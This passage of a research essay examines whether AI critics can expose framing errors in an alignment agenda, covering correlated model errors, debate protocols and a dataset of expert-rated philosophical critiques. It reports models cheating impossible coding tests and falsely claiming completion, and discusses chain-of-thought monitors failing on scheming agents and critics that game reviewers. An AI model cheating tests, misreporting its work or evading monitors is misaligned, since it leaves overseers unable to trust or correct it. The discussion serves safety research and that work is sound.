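where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, ten judges count as ten, and if φ is 1, they count as one. Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, where independent voters of the same quality would have managed about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 pairs, and independence would predict fewer than one.

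Other panels gave similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges counted as 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, 21 model-prompt combinations counted as 2.6.

By the same formula, the ten critics with the 75% blind spot have a correlation of 0.75 and count as 1.3 independent critics. Kohli's models were less alike, with a correlation of 0.39. If ten critics had that correlation, each succeeded 20% of the time, and still either all shared a blind spot or all worked independently, they would catch the error about 39% of the time. The critics with the 75% blind spot would catch it 25% of the time, and fully independent critics 89%. Applying Kohli's figure to critics is a stretch, though, because his models chose between three labels and a critic has to come up with an objection.

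Effective votes also understate what a panel of critics can do, because a critique can succeed without a majority if one critic gets it right and one person recognises it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, less than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them. The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, since 15 random guesses on a four-option question would include the correct answer about as often. Models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so counting votes would often favour the mistake.

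Studies of open-ended criticism are closer to what an agenda critic would do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the limitations that models and experts listed for papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to emphasise similar limitations, while the experts gave different, complementary ones. In the study of Nature-family reviews, one AI reviewer raised 27% of the human reviewers' points and three together raised 46%, whereas three independent reviewers with the same individual rate would have raised about 61%.

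AI reviewers built in different ways overlap less in the errors they catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and recorded which ones each of six review systems caught. The correlation between any two systems' catches ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Two of the best systems were Skepthical, which retrieves and reads the papers that an article cites, and Claude Code, an agent that wrote and ran its own numerical checks. Their correlation was 0.27 overall and about 0.04 for each of citation errors and numerical errors. Skepthical includes the same Claude model that ran Claude Code, so which errors a system catches evidently depends on how it works as well as on the model inside it.

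In nearly all these studies, the researchers knew the right answers or had planted the errors themselves. Framing errors might be more correlated than the errors these studies measured, because when a whole field shares a framing error, most of the field's text supports it. On an exam question, much of a model's training text supports the right answer.

People share errors too, so the fair comparison for a group of AI critics is a group of human critics. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of question, about twice the figure for the models. The estimate is rough because he treated the annotators as interchangeable. The annotators were also not colleagues, and ten alignment researchers who trained together and read the same papers would probably count as fewer independent votes.

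### What would make critics differ

The easiest remedy is to use models from different developers, but it helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, correlations were just 0.05 higher between models from the same developer than between models from different ones, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. When he kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the effective number of votes fell to 1.9, because the best models failed on the same hard items. SynthAVE found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Even at 0.34, 21 judges from 21 different families would count as only 2.7 effective votes.

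Superficial changes to a single model do even less to diversify errors. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left Kohli's figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9, which means their errors became more alike.

Critics trained on different data might differ more, but developers rarely disclose training data, so an outsider has to judge from the outputs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. Answers built from the same patterns compress well together, so they measured how much one model's answers help a compression program shorten another's, for each pair of models, after removing the effect of similar character frequencies.

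Tieman and Markou then compared how much pairs of models differed with the mistakes those models shared on ten separate benchmarks. The pairs that differed most in their patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that differed least (0.086 against 0.167). Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning had almost the same excess agreement as pairs whose answers differed least (0.139 against 0.141). So two critics whose objections look different might still miss the same errors. A developer could use the compression measure to choose critics, although Tieman and Markou have not tested whether a team chosen this way performs better.

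Some of the similarity may come from the later stages of training. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. It is therefore worth trying to train critics differently at these stages, for example by rewarding a model for correct objections that other critics missed. Developers could do this only on problems whose errors they already knew, since they would have to judge which objections were correct.

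Restricted reading is meant to keep a critic from adopting the agenda's framing. A developer could give one critic only the goal, that Agent N+1 should not scheme, and raw records of the agent's behaviour, then ask it to write its own list of research questions. Comparing that list with the agenda might reveal a question that the agenda leaves out. But a model that read the field's papers in training still knows them when its instructions omit them. Removing them from the training data would mean training a new model, and that model might know too little to find anything. Zubeldia and colleagues found that familiarity with a field's literature helped models review papers without tools. The models caught 47% of planted citation errors in machine learning, whose literature they appeared to know better, and 17% in astrophysics. About a quarter of the difference arose because the machine-learning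 errors were easier to spot with general knowledge of the field.

The most practical option may be to give critics opposed assignments. One critic could defend an assumption while another attacked it, or each of ten could suppose that a different assumption was false and work out which results would no longer hold. A critic told to suppose that chains of thought do not reflect a model's real reasoning does not have to doubt them unprompted. It only has to trace the consequences, and it would soon question the monitor that depends on reading them. Zubeldia and colleagues found that naming four kinds of error to look for raised detection by 8 to 16 percentage points on the astrophysics papers, but it also raised false positives from between 1% and 9% to between 17% and 27%. Telling a critic to attack an assumption will probably also produce more false positives. Someone also has to list the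 assumptions first, and any that are left out will not be assigned a critic.

People could supply some of the independence that AI critics lack, but only if their own views stay independent of the models. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that peer reviews of the same paper increasingly make the same points, including reviews that software did not flag as AI-written. Some unflagged reviews may still be AI-written, and the study does not show that AI caused the change. But if reviewers are taking their objections from the same few models, adding a person to a panel of AI critics will add less independence than it appears to.

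## Theory: can people judge the critiques?

If an AI critic finds a real framing error in the research agenda, researchers might not believe it and so change nothing. They might also believe a wrong objection and abandon good work. The usual reason for optimism about both problems is that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced themselves.

### Checking and producing

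Checking work is often easier than producing it. A proof that took a year to find, for example, may take an afternoon to check. In his 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike gave "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism, and he thought it held for alignment research as well. The speaker in a talk called *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described this principle as a common theme of scalable oversight, the methods that help people judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. In these methods, people evaluate work instead of producing it, and AI assistance makes the evaluation easier.

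The principle has exceptions. When Leike extended it to academic research in general in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the discussion with his audience turned to signatures. Signing your name is easier than working out whether a scribble is your signature. The reverse is true of digital signatures because they come with a checking procedure that anyone can use, while forging one without the secret key is hard. Computer code falls in between. It is fairly easy to check by running it, but finding a subtle bug by reading alone can be as hard as writing the program.

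A criticism of a research agenda is often hard to judge because it rarely comes with a way to check it, and the people judging it usually accept the framing it attacks. For example, a researcher who has spent two years on honesty tests would have to decide whether those tests are informative, relying partly on what she learned from them.

Training makes the problem worse. One reader of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that optimising for strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it. The reader concluded that evaluation is not easier than generation where Goodhart's law is the main problem. The objection applies most strongly to a critic trained on reviewers' verdicts, and less to a general-purpose model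 that is only asked for criticism.

A defender of the principle can reply that people who cannot evaluate alignment ideas from an AI system cannot evaluate them from a colleague either, in which case the field is in trouble with or without AI. Carlsmith accepts part of this but points out that people reading a colleague's work also have evidence from the colleague's motives, since they usually know that the colleague is trying to do good research. He compares the situation to a detective who believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because most people could not invent one, though a superintelligence could. A similar problem arises with critiques from AI systems well short of superintelligence. A long, specific and well-referenced objection from a person is some evidence of a real problem, because few people would put that much work into an imaginary one. The same objection from a language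 model is weaker evidence, because the model can write one about anything in a minute.

### Three ways to settle a critique

How much this matters depends on what could settle the objection. Experiments can settle some objections, and proofs or counterexamples can settle others, but for some people have only argument. The plan to have Agent N help assess its successor, Agent N+1, is open to objections of all three kinds.

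Suppose the critic claims that the chain-of-thought monitor will fail on any agent that has gone through the training against visible bad intentions. Researchers can test this by making two copies of a small model that exploits loopholes and giving one of them the training. Then they set both copies the same tasks and measure what share of each copy's cheats the monitor catches. If it catches 90% of the untrained copy's cheats and 20% of the trained copy's, the critic is right, however poor its reasoning was. If the figures are 90% and 88%, the critic is wrong, at least about models of that size.

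A counterexample can settle a different objection. Say the team compares its papers in pairs and, when it finds no connection within any pair, treats all the papers as independent. The critic replies that this rule is invalid and describes three papers. Papers A and B each have a 50% chance of being wrong, independently of each other. Paper C is wrong whenever A and B are both right or both wrong. There are four equally likely cases:

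| Paper A | Paper B | Paper C |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | wrong |
| right | wrong | right |
| wrong | right | right |
| wrong | wrong | wrong |

Knowing whether one paper is wrong doesn't help you predict whether either of the others is, so every pair passes the team's check. But all three are wrong in one case out of four, and the team's rule would give one in eight. A reviewer who had never thought about such group dependencies could confirm this counterexample in a minute. It refutes the rule but doesn't show whether the team's actual papers are connected in this way.

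Neither method is available for some objections. For example, the critic might claim that the programme is estimating the wrong quantity. The overall safety assessment gives the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but Agent N+1 will also help to assess Agent N+2. An agent with no hidden objective could pass, make mistakes that nobody catches, and produce a confident but false assessment of its successor. Bowkis and colleagues raise this in a footnote and add that the assessment must also estimate whether people can check Agent N+1's research well enough to assess Agent N+2. How much effort the programme should move to this second question depends on how likely such mistakes are in agents that do not exist yet.

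Researchers can still get a testable prediction from that objection. They need to find something they would observe now if and only if the critic were right, and agree on the test before they run it. They could build 100 small models, plant a hidden objective in half of them, and have an agent with a clean record on scheming tests study each model and estimate the probability that it is scheming. About 5% of the models that the agent gives a 5% chance should be scheming. If the true figure is 20%, an agent can pass the scheming tests and still produce misleading assessments. If the estimates are accurate, the objection loses some force. The experiment cannot show whether the estimates would stay accurate for more capable agents, so people would still have to argue about that.

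Other objections can be turned more completely into testable predictions. In the example of ten papers that share one theory, Bowkis and colleagues have in mind the persona selection model, which holds, roughly, that a language model learns to imitate many characters and that later training selects one of them. A critic might object that this theory stops describing agents after a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. If so, the theory's predictions should get worse as the amount of reinforcement learning grows. Researchers could write down the predictions, train versions of a small model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, and compare the predictions with how each version behaves.

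Many objections will not include a prediction, but a developer should not discard them for that reason. Some of the most important may be about what the programme should aim for, which no experiment would settle.

### Carlsmith's domains

Carlsmith uses a similar idea to divide research into three domains. In what he calls "number go up" domains, researchers can ask whether a precise metric improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Some alignment work is like this, including attempts to lower a measured rate of sycophancy. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, researchers ask less precise questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted or whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data. People have a good record of answering such questions, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments and to formal methods like mathematics. Progress is harder to judge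 where these are weaker. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

His last domain is conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements last much longer. Critiques that people can judge only by argument fall in this domain. Critiques that experiments or counterexamples can settle would fall under normal science. That is encouraging for AI critiques of the agenda, because Carlsmith considers alignment an unusually good field for experiments. Researchers can examine a model's behaviour and internal workings at the speed of a computer.

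People may be able to judge a critique's quality without knowing the right answer to the question it addresses. Carlsmith notes that analytic philosophers often agree on what counts as a forceful objection while disagreeing about the larger question. Reviewers might similarly agree that a critique deserves a reply. Carlsmith still regards the level of disagreement as a reason for pessimism. Alignment researchers also disagree about which work in their field is good, so a developer that wants critiques as good as those of top experts has to decide which experts to use as the standard.

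In a dispute in the comments on Carlsmith's essay, one reader argued that normal science itself depends on conceptual insight, and gave an example from neuroscience. Sources disagreed about how long certain chemical messengers take to be reabsorbed after nerve cells release them, with some giving about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The reader suspected that the 1-millisecond figure measured how quickly the chemical drifts out of the gap between cells, and that whoever derived it had assumed reabsorption was responsible. Repeating the experiment would give the same figure, so finding the mistake requires asking what the experiment measures.

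This is a small-scale framing error, and Carlsmith's reply suggests how an AI critic might help. He agreed that noticing the mistake takes conceptual thinking, but his categories depend on how people can check a claim once they have it. If an AI system had proposed the same explanation, scientists could probably have tested it.

The reader objected that a person can usually verify a system's report that a paper is missing a specific key idea, but nobody can verify a report that nothing is missing. The reader had already seen language models approve of theories that contained a basic confusion. Carlsmith compared this to asking an AI system for a better model architecture, where people can measure whether a proposal works without knowing what else the system might have proposed. Another participant suggested modest standards, for example that the system should not be much worse than human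 researchers at raising important considerations.

The two positions are compatible. Carlsmith's reply is about precision (the share of reported flaws that are real), while the reader's position is about recall (the share of real flaws that the critic reports). People may be able to check each objection in a report without knowing which flaws the report leaves out. The comparison with architectures understates how harmful an omission can be, because a developer that misses a better architecture loses some efficiency, but one that misses a flaw in a safety case may deploy a dangerous agent.

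Another comment in the same discussion explains why bad framings can last. Bad scientific ideas die because scientists who are right can keep collecting evidence until the doubters give in. Bad ideas in philosophy survive because they can't be defeated this way, and their supporters can rise in the profession and hire one another. An alignment agenda that can be challenged only by argument runs the same risk.

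### Why a wrong critique may pass review

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect people to miss more errors in research done by AI than in research done by humans. They are writing about papers and safety assessments, but their reasons apply to critiques too.

One problem is optimisation for approval, another case of Goodhart's law. A critic trained on reviewers' verdicts may learn to offer familiar worries in confident prose. Even without such training, a developer selects for the same qualities if it generates 1,000 critiques and reads only the ten that a model of human preferences rates highest.

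Today's models already try to pass off bad work. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and incomplete work that a model presents as finished. They also report results on impossible coding tasks for two models current in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. The coding faults are fairly easy to catch because someone can run the code. A critic could similarly invent a framing error when it has found none, but a reader can't check that by running code.

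A model's critique can also contain alien mistakes. It may avoid common human faults, such as exaggeration or bias against a rival method, and still misdescribe an experiment in a way that no one who had read the paper would.

The number of critiques also makes them harder to judge. If reading one properly takes half an hour, reading 200 takes 100 hours, and the critic can produce another 200 by the next morning. Reviewers who have to hurry will catch less. Some correct arguments may also depend on concepts that people do not have. Bowkis and colleagues raise this possibility about solutions for aligning superintelligence, but an objection to people's concepts may be especially likely to need new ones. Reviewers could then reject the best critique because they cannot follow it, or accept a meaningless one because they are used to not following. A critic with aims of its own could also bias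 the agenda through the objections it raises or leaves out.

### Debate

Better reviewers would help somewhat. Bowkis and colleagues mention careful selection and training of judges, interfaces that highlight the important decisions in a piece of work, and the Delphi method, a structured way for experts to revise their estimates after seeing one another's. They expect that these measures will not be enough, so they turn to protocols that break a hard judgement into easier ones. The best known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

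Suppose the critic objects that the programme's honesty tests reveal nothing about how Agent N+1 behaves unsupervised. A debate about the objection could run as follows:

1. One AI system argues that the objection is correct, and another, often a copy of the same model, argues that it is not.
2. The system defending the objection gives its main reasons.
3. Its opponent disputes the reason that it considers weakest.
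4. The defender supports that reason with smaller claims, and the opponent disputes one of those.
5. They continue until they disagree about something that the human judge can check, such as whether all the tests in a certain paper began with the same instructions.
6. The judge decides that point and with it the debate. In training, the winner receives a reward and the loser a penalty.

If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the debate goes five levels down, the full argument has 100,000 claims at the bottom, but the judge checks only one. This can work because a false conclusion needs a false claim somewhere beneath it, and an honest opponent can steer the debate towards that claim. Irving and his co-authors supported this idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can check answers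 to problems in NP, a class whose answers have short proofs. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger.

The analogy assumes that the honest debater can find the false claim, but this assumption can fail. In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument with so many steps that neither side knows which one is wrong.

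Large numbers provide an example. A computer can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding any of them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number has no such factors, and splits this into many smaller claims, each that a particular range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, it would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater can make the argument without knowing where the factors are either.

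A defender of the alignment programme could support it, even unintentionally, with 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. A critic might have good reason to reject the conclusion but not know which step to challenge. If it picks a step at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The judge cannot accept an unspecific claim that there is an error, since a dishonest critic could say the same about 100 sound steps.

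### Replies to the problem of obfuscated arguments

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed two answers, the first of which is doubly-efficient debate (2023). The 2018 guarantee allowed the honest debater an unrealistic amount of computation. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs only a feasible amount, even against an opponent with vastly more. One debater commits to every step of a procedure that a person could in principle follow to reach the answer, with human judgement consulted at certain points. The other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because the procedure is of manageable length, an honest debater can go through it and find the mistake.

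The guarantee therefore covers only questions for which such a procedure exists. A check of a long statistical analysis might qualify. It is much harder to see what procedure would determine whether a research programme addresses the right question.

In prover-estimator debate (2025), the prover breaks its conclusion into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then has to show that some of these probabilities are wrong, and the debate continues on a claim where the two disagree. The estimator never has to locate a flaw in the argument. If the prover cannot tell the flawed claim from the sound ones either, it cannot improve on the estimates, so it gains nothing by hiding the error well.

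This result depends on a condition called stability, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An argument with 100 essential steps is unstable because the conclusion is certain if every step is certain, but has only a 37% chance of being right if each step has an independent 99% chance. The protocol may therefore fail to establish a true conclusion when the only known argument for it is unstable. It is unknown whether good arguments about research agendas are usually stable. An objection that rests on several separate reasons would be more likely to be stable than one that rests on a long chain of steps.

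Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, still do not think that existing protocols can handle a whole safety assessment. One of their objections is that the protocols assume a human judge can answer each small question clearly and correctly, but some small questions in alignment remain hard. For example, however long a debate went on, experts could still disagree about how relevant an experiment on a model organism (a model in which researchers have deliberately created a fault) is to whether Agent N+1 is scheming. Breaking a question into smaller ones is still useful if the smaller ones are easier, but nobody has established how often they are.

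Their other objection is about combining the answers to the small questions. In the original form of debate, the claims form a deductive argument, so combining them is simple. In a safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and the errors may be correlated, as in the ten papers that share a theory. Even a judge who had settled every small question perfectly would not know how likely the answers were to be wrong together. Agenda criticism has the same problem, because the judge would have to combine many partial doubts about a programme into a decision on whether to change it.

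Carlsmith has a more general doubt about how far such methods reach. He thinks a large team of untrained crowd workers would judge new string theory badly even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. But he adds that at first developers only need to evaluate work at the level of top human experts, and that this is substantially easier than evaluating superhuman work.

### How many accepted critiques would be right

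Reviewers can be fairly good at judging critiques and still end up with mostly wrong ones, because real framing errors are probably rare. Suppose that an AI system produces 200 critiques of the programme and that 4 of them identify real framing errors. The reviewers accept 80% of the real ones and 10% of the rest. They accept about 3 real critiques (0.8 × 4 = 3.2) and about 20 wrong ones (0.1 × 196 = 19.6), so the share of accepted critiques that are right is

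3.2 / (3.2 + 19.6) ≈ 14%.

The numbers are invented, but they show which improvements matter. It helps to write the calculation in terms of odds:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of real critiques accepted / share of wrong critiques accepted).

Here the odds before review that a critique is real are 4 to 196, or 1 to 49. The reviewers are 8 times as likely to accept a real critique as a wrong one, so the odds that an accepted critique is real are about 1 to 6. For even odds, they would have to be 49 times as likely to accept a real critique. The table shows how some changes would affect these odds, with everything else the same.

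| Change | Real critiques accepted | Wrong critiques accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 19.6 | 14% |
| Reviewers accept every real critique | 4.0 | 19.6 | 17% |
| Reviewers accept 5% of wrong critiques | 3.2 | 9.8 | 25% |
| Two independent reviewers must both accept | 2.6 | 2.0 | 57% |
| Two reviewers with shared biases must both accept | 2.9 | 9.8 | 23% |
| The critic finds 20 real errors in 200 critiques | 16.0 | 18.0 | 47% |
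| The critic learns to please reviewers, who accept 40% of wrong critiques | 3.2 | 78.4 | 4% |

The reviewers already accept most real errors, so getting better at recognising them adds little, while rejecting wrong critiques more reliably adds more. A second reviewer helps a great deal if the two judge independently, although together they also reject more of the real critiques. In the row with shared biases, most of this benefit disappears because the second reviewer accepts half of the wrong critiques that the first accepted, and 90% of the real ones. This row is probably closer to what would happen if both reviewers came from the same small field.

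Generating more critiques of the same quality does not change the share of accepted critiques that are real. With 2,000 critiques, the reviewers would accept 32 real ones and 196 wrong ones, so the share would still be 14%, and they would have to read ten times as much. If they hurried and accepted 20% of the wrong ones, the share would fall to about 8%. A better critic helps much more, because a larger fraction of its critiques are real before review begins.

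Whether it is acceptable for only 14% of accepted critiques to be correct depends on what the team does after accepting one. If every accepted critique leads to a week-long experiment, the team spends about 23 weeks and tests 3 real framing errors, or roughly 7 weeks for each. That is worthwhile if the alternative is years of work on the wrong question. If the team instead abandons a line of research whenever it accepts a critique, it would be making a mistake six times out of seven. It makes sense to test objections even when the evidence for them is weak, but to require strong evidence before acting on them.

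Tests would then remove most of the wrong critiques. Suppose researchers could test all the accepted critiques, and 90% of the real ones and 5% of the wrong ones passed. About 3 real critiques and 1 wrong one would remain, so 75% of those would be right. A critique that people can judge only by argument would still have a 14% chance of being right, unless the reviewers had other evidence about the critic, such as its record on testable objections. If half of those objections had held up, the reviewers could reasonably start from much better odds than 1 to 49 for the untestable ones, although a critic that is good at predicting experiments might be worse at judging aims.

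## Experiments on judging conceptual arguments

The acceptance rates in that example were guesses. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has measured how well language models tell good arguments from bad ones on questions that no experiment can settle. The team includes Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Linh Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner. It mainly uses LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of positions, critiques of them and experts' ratings of the critiques. The team can use these ratings to compare a model's verdict on a critique with an expert's, and one expert's with another's.

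### Why the team rates arguments

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) uses "conceptual" much as Carlsmith does, for questions whose answers people can argue about but not check. Whether people have free will is a conceptual question in this sense, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer. Many questions are only partly conceptual. Mathematicians can prove that a set of requirements for a voting system is inconsistent, but it takes judgement to say whether a formal definition of fairness captures what people mean by the word. Deciding whether an honesty test measures honesty takes the same sort of judgement.

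In a 2026 forum post, Cooper gives two reasons why so much AI safety work is hard to check. It often concerns systems more capable than any person, which have no obvious precedent, and people may have to get some decisions right the first time.

Without known answers, the team grades a model on its assessment of arguments rather than on its conclusions, on the premise that people agree about these assessments more easily. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Bob could reply that the view conflicts with common intuitions about cases like the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save several others, or that it runs into trouble when infinite amounts of well-being are at stake. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that both replies are sensible if Alice has not already dealt with them,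 that the reply about intuitions attacks something more central, and that the reply about infinity is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the reply about infinity becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice limits her claim to finite cases. Because the force of a critique depends on what the original argument claims, the team pairs each critique with a particular text.

Cooper and colleagues admit that the premise is hard to justify in theory. They point out that few high-level philosophical debates have ever ended, but that both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important. They also note that textbooks mostly teach arguments. Carlsmith made a similar observation about analytic philosophers.

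They also assume that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions. This is plausible, but their only support for it is that people usually approach philosophical questions this way. A programme leader with accurate ratings for 50 objections to a safety case would still have to decide what the objections together imply about the case.

### How the experts rate a critique

The 2025 paper describes 951 rated critiques of 442 positions on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. The team adapted 168 of the positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. They took others from students' philosophy coursework or wrote them themselves, sometimes with a model's help.

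Models wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the team had models produce a large number and asked its best model judges to rate them. It kept some on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. People made the final selection. The model-written critiques are therefore harder to judge than a random sample would be.

Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

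- **Centrality:** how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** the proportion of the critique that is true.
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- **Dead weight:** the proportion of the critique that has nothing to do with whether the position is right.
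- **Single issue:** whether the critique sticks to one point.
- **Overall:** how good the critique is, all things considered.

Centrality is defined fairly precisely. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and that either would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X alone would lower the probability of Z to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3.

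Raters often split credit between centrality and strength differently because a critique rarely states exactly which claim it attacks. One critique in the dataset objects that approval voting, in which voters can back as many candidates as they like, forces people to vote strategically. Cooper gave it a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while another rater, Lukas Finnveden, gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.34 for Cooper and 0.32 for Finnveden, so they nearly agree on how much damage the critique does. The team starts from this product when setting the overall rating, which both raters put at 0.35.

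Several of the rules count against writing that is persuasive but empty. A critique is no stronger for reporting that most philosophers disagree with the position. A critique should generally score zero if it says only that the position fails to justify its claims, or that a policy could have downsides without naming any. If a position has two equally plausible readings, the rater uses the one that makes the critique look worse.

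Rating a short position and critique takes 5 to 15 minutes. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, Oesterheld 211, Kastner 130 and Nguyen 103, and two other people rated a few dozen each. Except in some early ratings, the raters could not see who or what had written a critique, but they could often tell from the style.

### A wrong critique that Claude Opus 4 rated 0.9

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. It runs as follows:

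1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise is a claim about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and somebody who thinks all morality is nonsense could confirm it by asking her. The moral claim comes in with the second premise, which implies that if Aunt Dahlia believes something ought to happen, then it ought to happen. Three experts gave overall ratings of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00 to a critique in the dataset that explains this. Another critique wrongly objects that the argument does not get from "is" to "ought", because the first premise already contains an "ought".

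The same experts gave the wrong critique almost nothing. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model released in 2025, rated it as excellent.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Oesterheld | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Nguyen | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Opus 4 almost saw the mistake. It noted that the first premise is grammatically descriptive, but then decided that the premise implicitly introduces moral content through the belief it reports, and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues consider the failure fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding examples of rated critiques to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

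The critique is persuasive because the argument does hide an "ought", but in a different premise from the one criticized. An agenda critic could make the same mistake. In the earlier example, training against visible bad intentions makes a chain-of-thought monitor useless, and a critic that noticed the failure might blame the monitor's design. Reviewers who already suspected a problem would find this convincing, and the team would spend months on a better monitor.

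### How closely the experts agree

To compare two raters on all seven dimensions, the team adds up the differences between their scores, giving some more weight than others:

distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue,

where each term stands for the absolute difference between the raters. (If the expert finds the critique too unclear to understand, only the overall and clarity ratings count.) On the wrong critique about Aunt Dahlia, the distance between Cooper and Opus 4 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.73. Identical ratings would give 0.

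Cooper's and Oesterheld's ratings differed by an average of 0.139 on the 209 critiques they both rated. On the same critiques, the ratings of GPT-5, the best model the team tested in 2025, differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.208. Kastner's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.159, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5, and Nguyen's by 0.151, compared with 0.211. The experts disagreed noticeably with one another, but GPT-5 disagreed with Cooper 28% to 50% more than her colleagues did.

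The team ran a more careful test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some, without seeing one another's scores. They then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours in meetings, and further in writing. Raters were supposed to change a score only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed. Their first ratings were between 0.081 and 0.127 away from the average of everyone's final ratings, and their final ratings were between 0.058 and 0.069 away. GPT-5's ratings were 0.169 away.

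The discussion brought the raters to within 0.3 of one another on the overall quality of most critiques they had disagreed about, including one whose conclusion some of them accepted and others rejected. This is good evidence for the premise, although colleagues who talk for eight hours may converge for reasons other than the strength of the arguments. The comparison also makes the raters look slightly better than they are, because each person's final scores are part of the average.

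Cooper also brought her ratings much closer to the eventual average by checking her own work. Before the discussion she went back over nearly all of them, which cut the distance from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best model judges while rechecking, but thought they helped little compared with simply looking again. If a second look by the same person removes more than a third of the error, a trial of the plan to have AI systems assist human reviewers needs a comparison group of reviewers who get the same extra time without the assistance.

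Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about a critique of the position that poverty does not make people unfree because only active interference by others can. According to the critique, it is odd to say that a person whose government removes their legs at birth is unfree to walk, but a person born without legs is not. Four raters gave the critique overall scores between 0.35 and 0.78, depending largely on how compelling they found the comparison.

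Another case concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and its ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about how far the position already accounted for that objection. The rating rules call an objection "priced in" if the position already accounts for it, and give it little or no credit.

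The value of a critique of a research agenda often depends on what the team behind it has already considered. Telling the alignment team at UK AISI that debate may never work is of little use if the team has already weighed that objection, but very useful if nobody has. Raters can therefore disagree about a critique because they assume different things about what the team has considered. Differences of interpretation like these caused more of the stubborn disagreements than the raters' own views on the underlying question did. Cooper and colleagues conclude that positions with more background are easier to rate. A developer could apply this by listing, next to each assumption in its agenda, the objections it has already considered and why it went ahead anyway.

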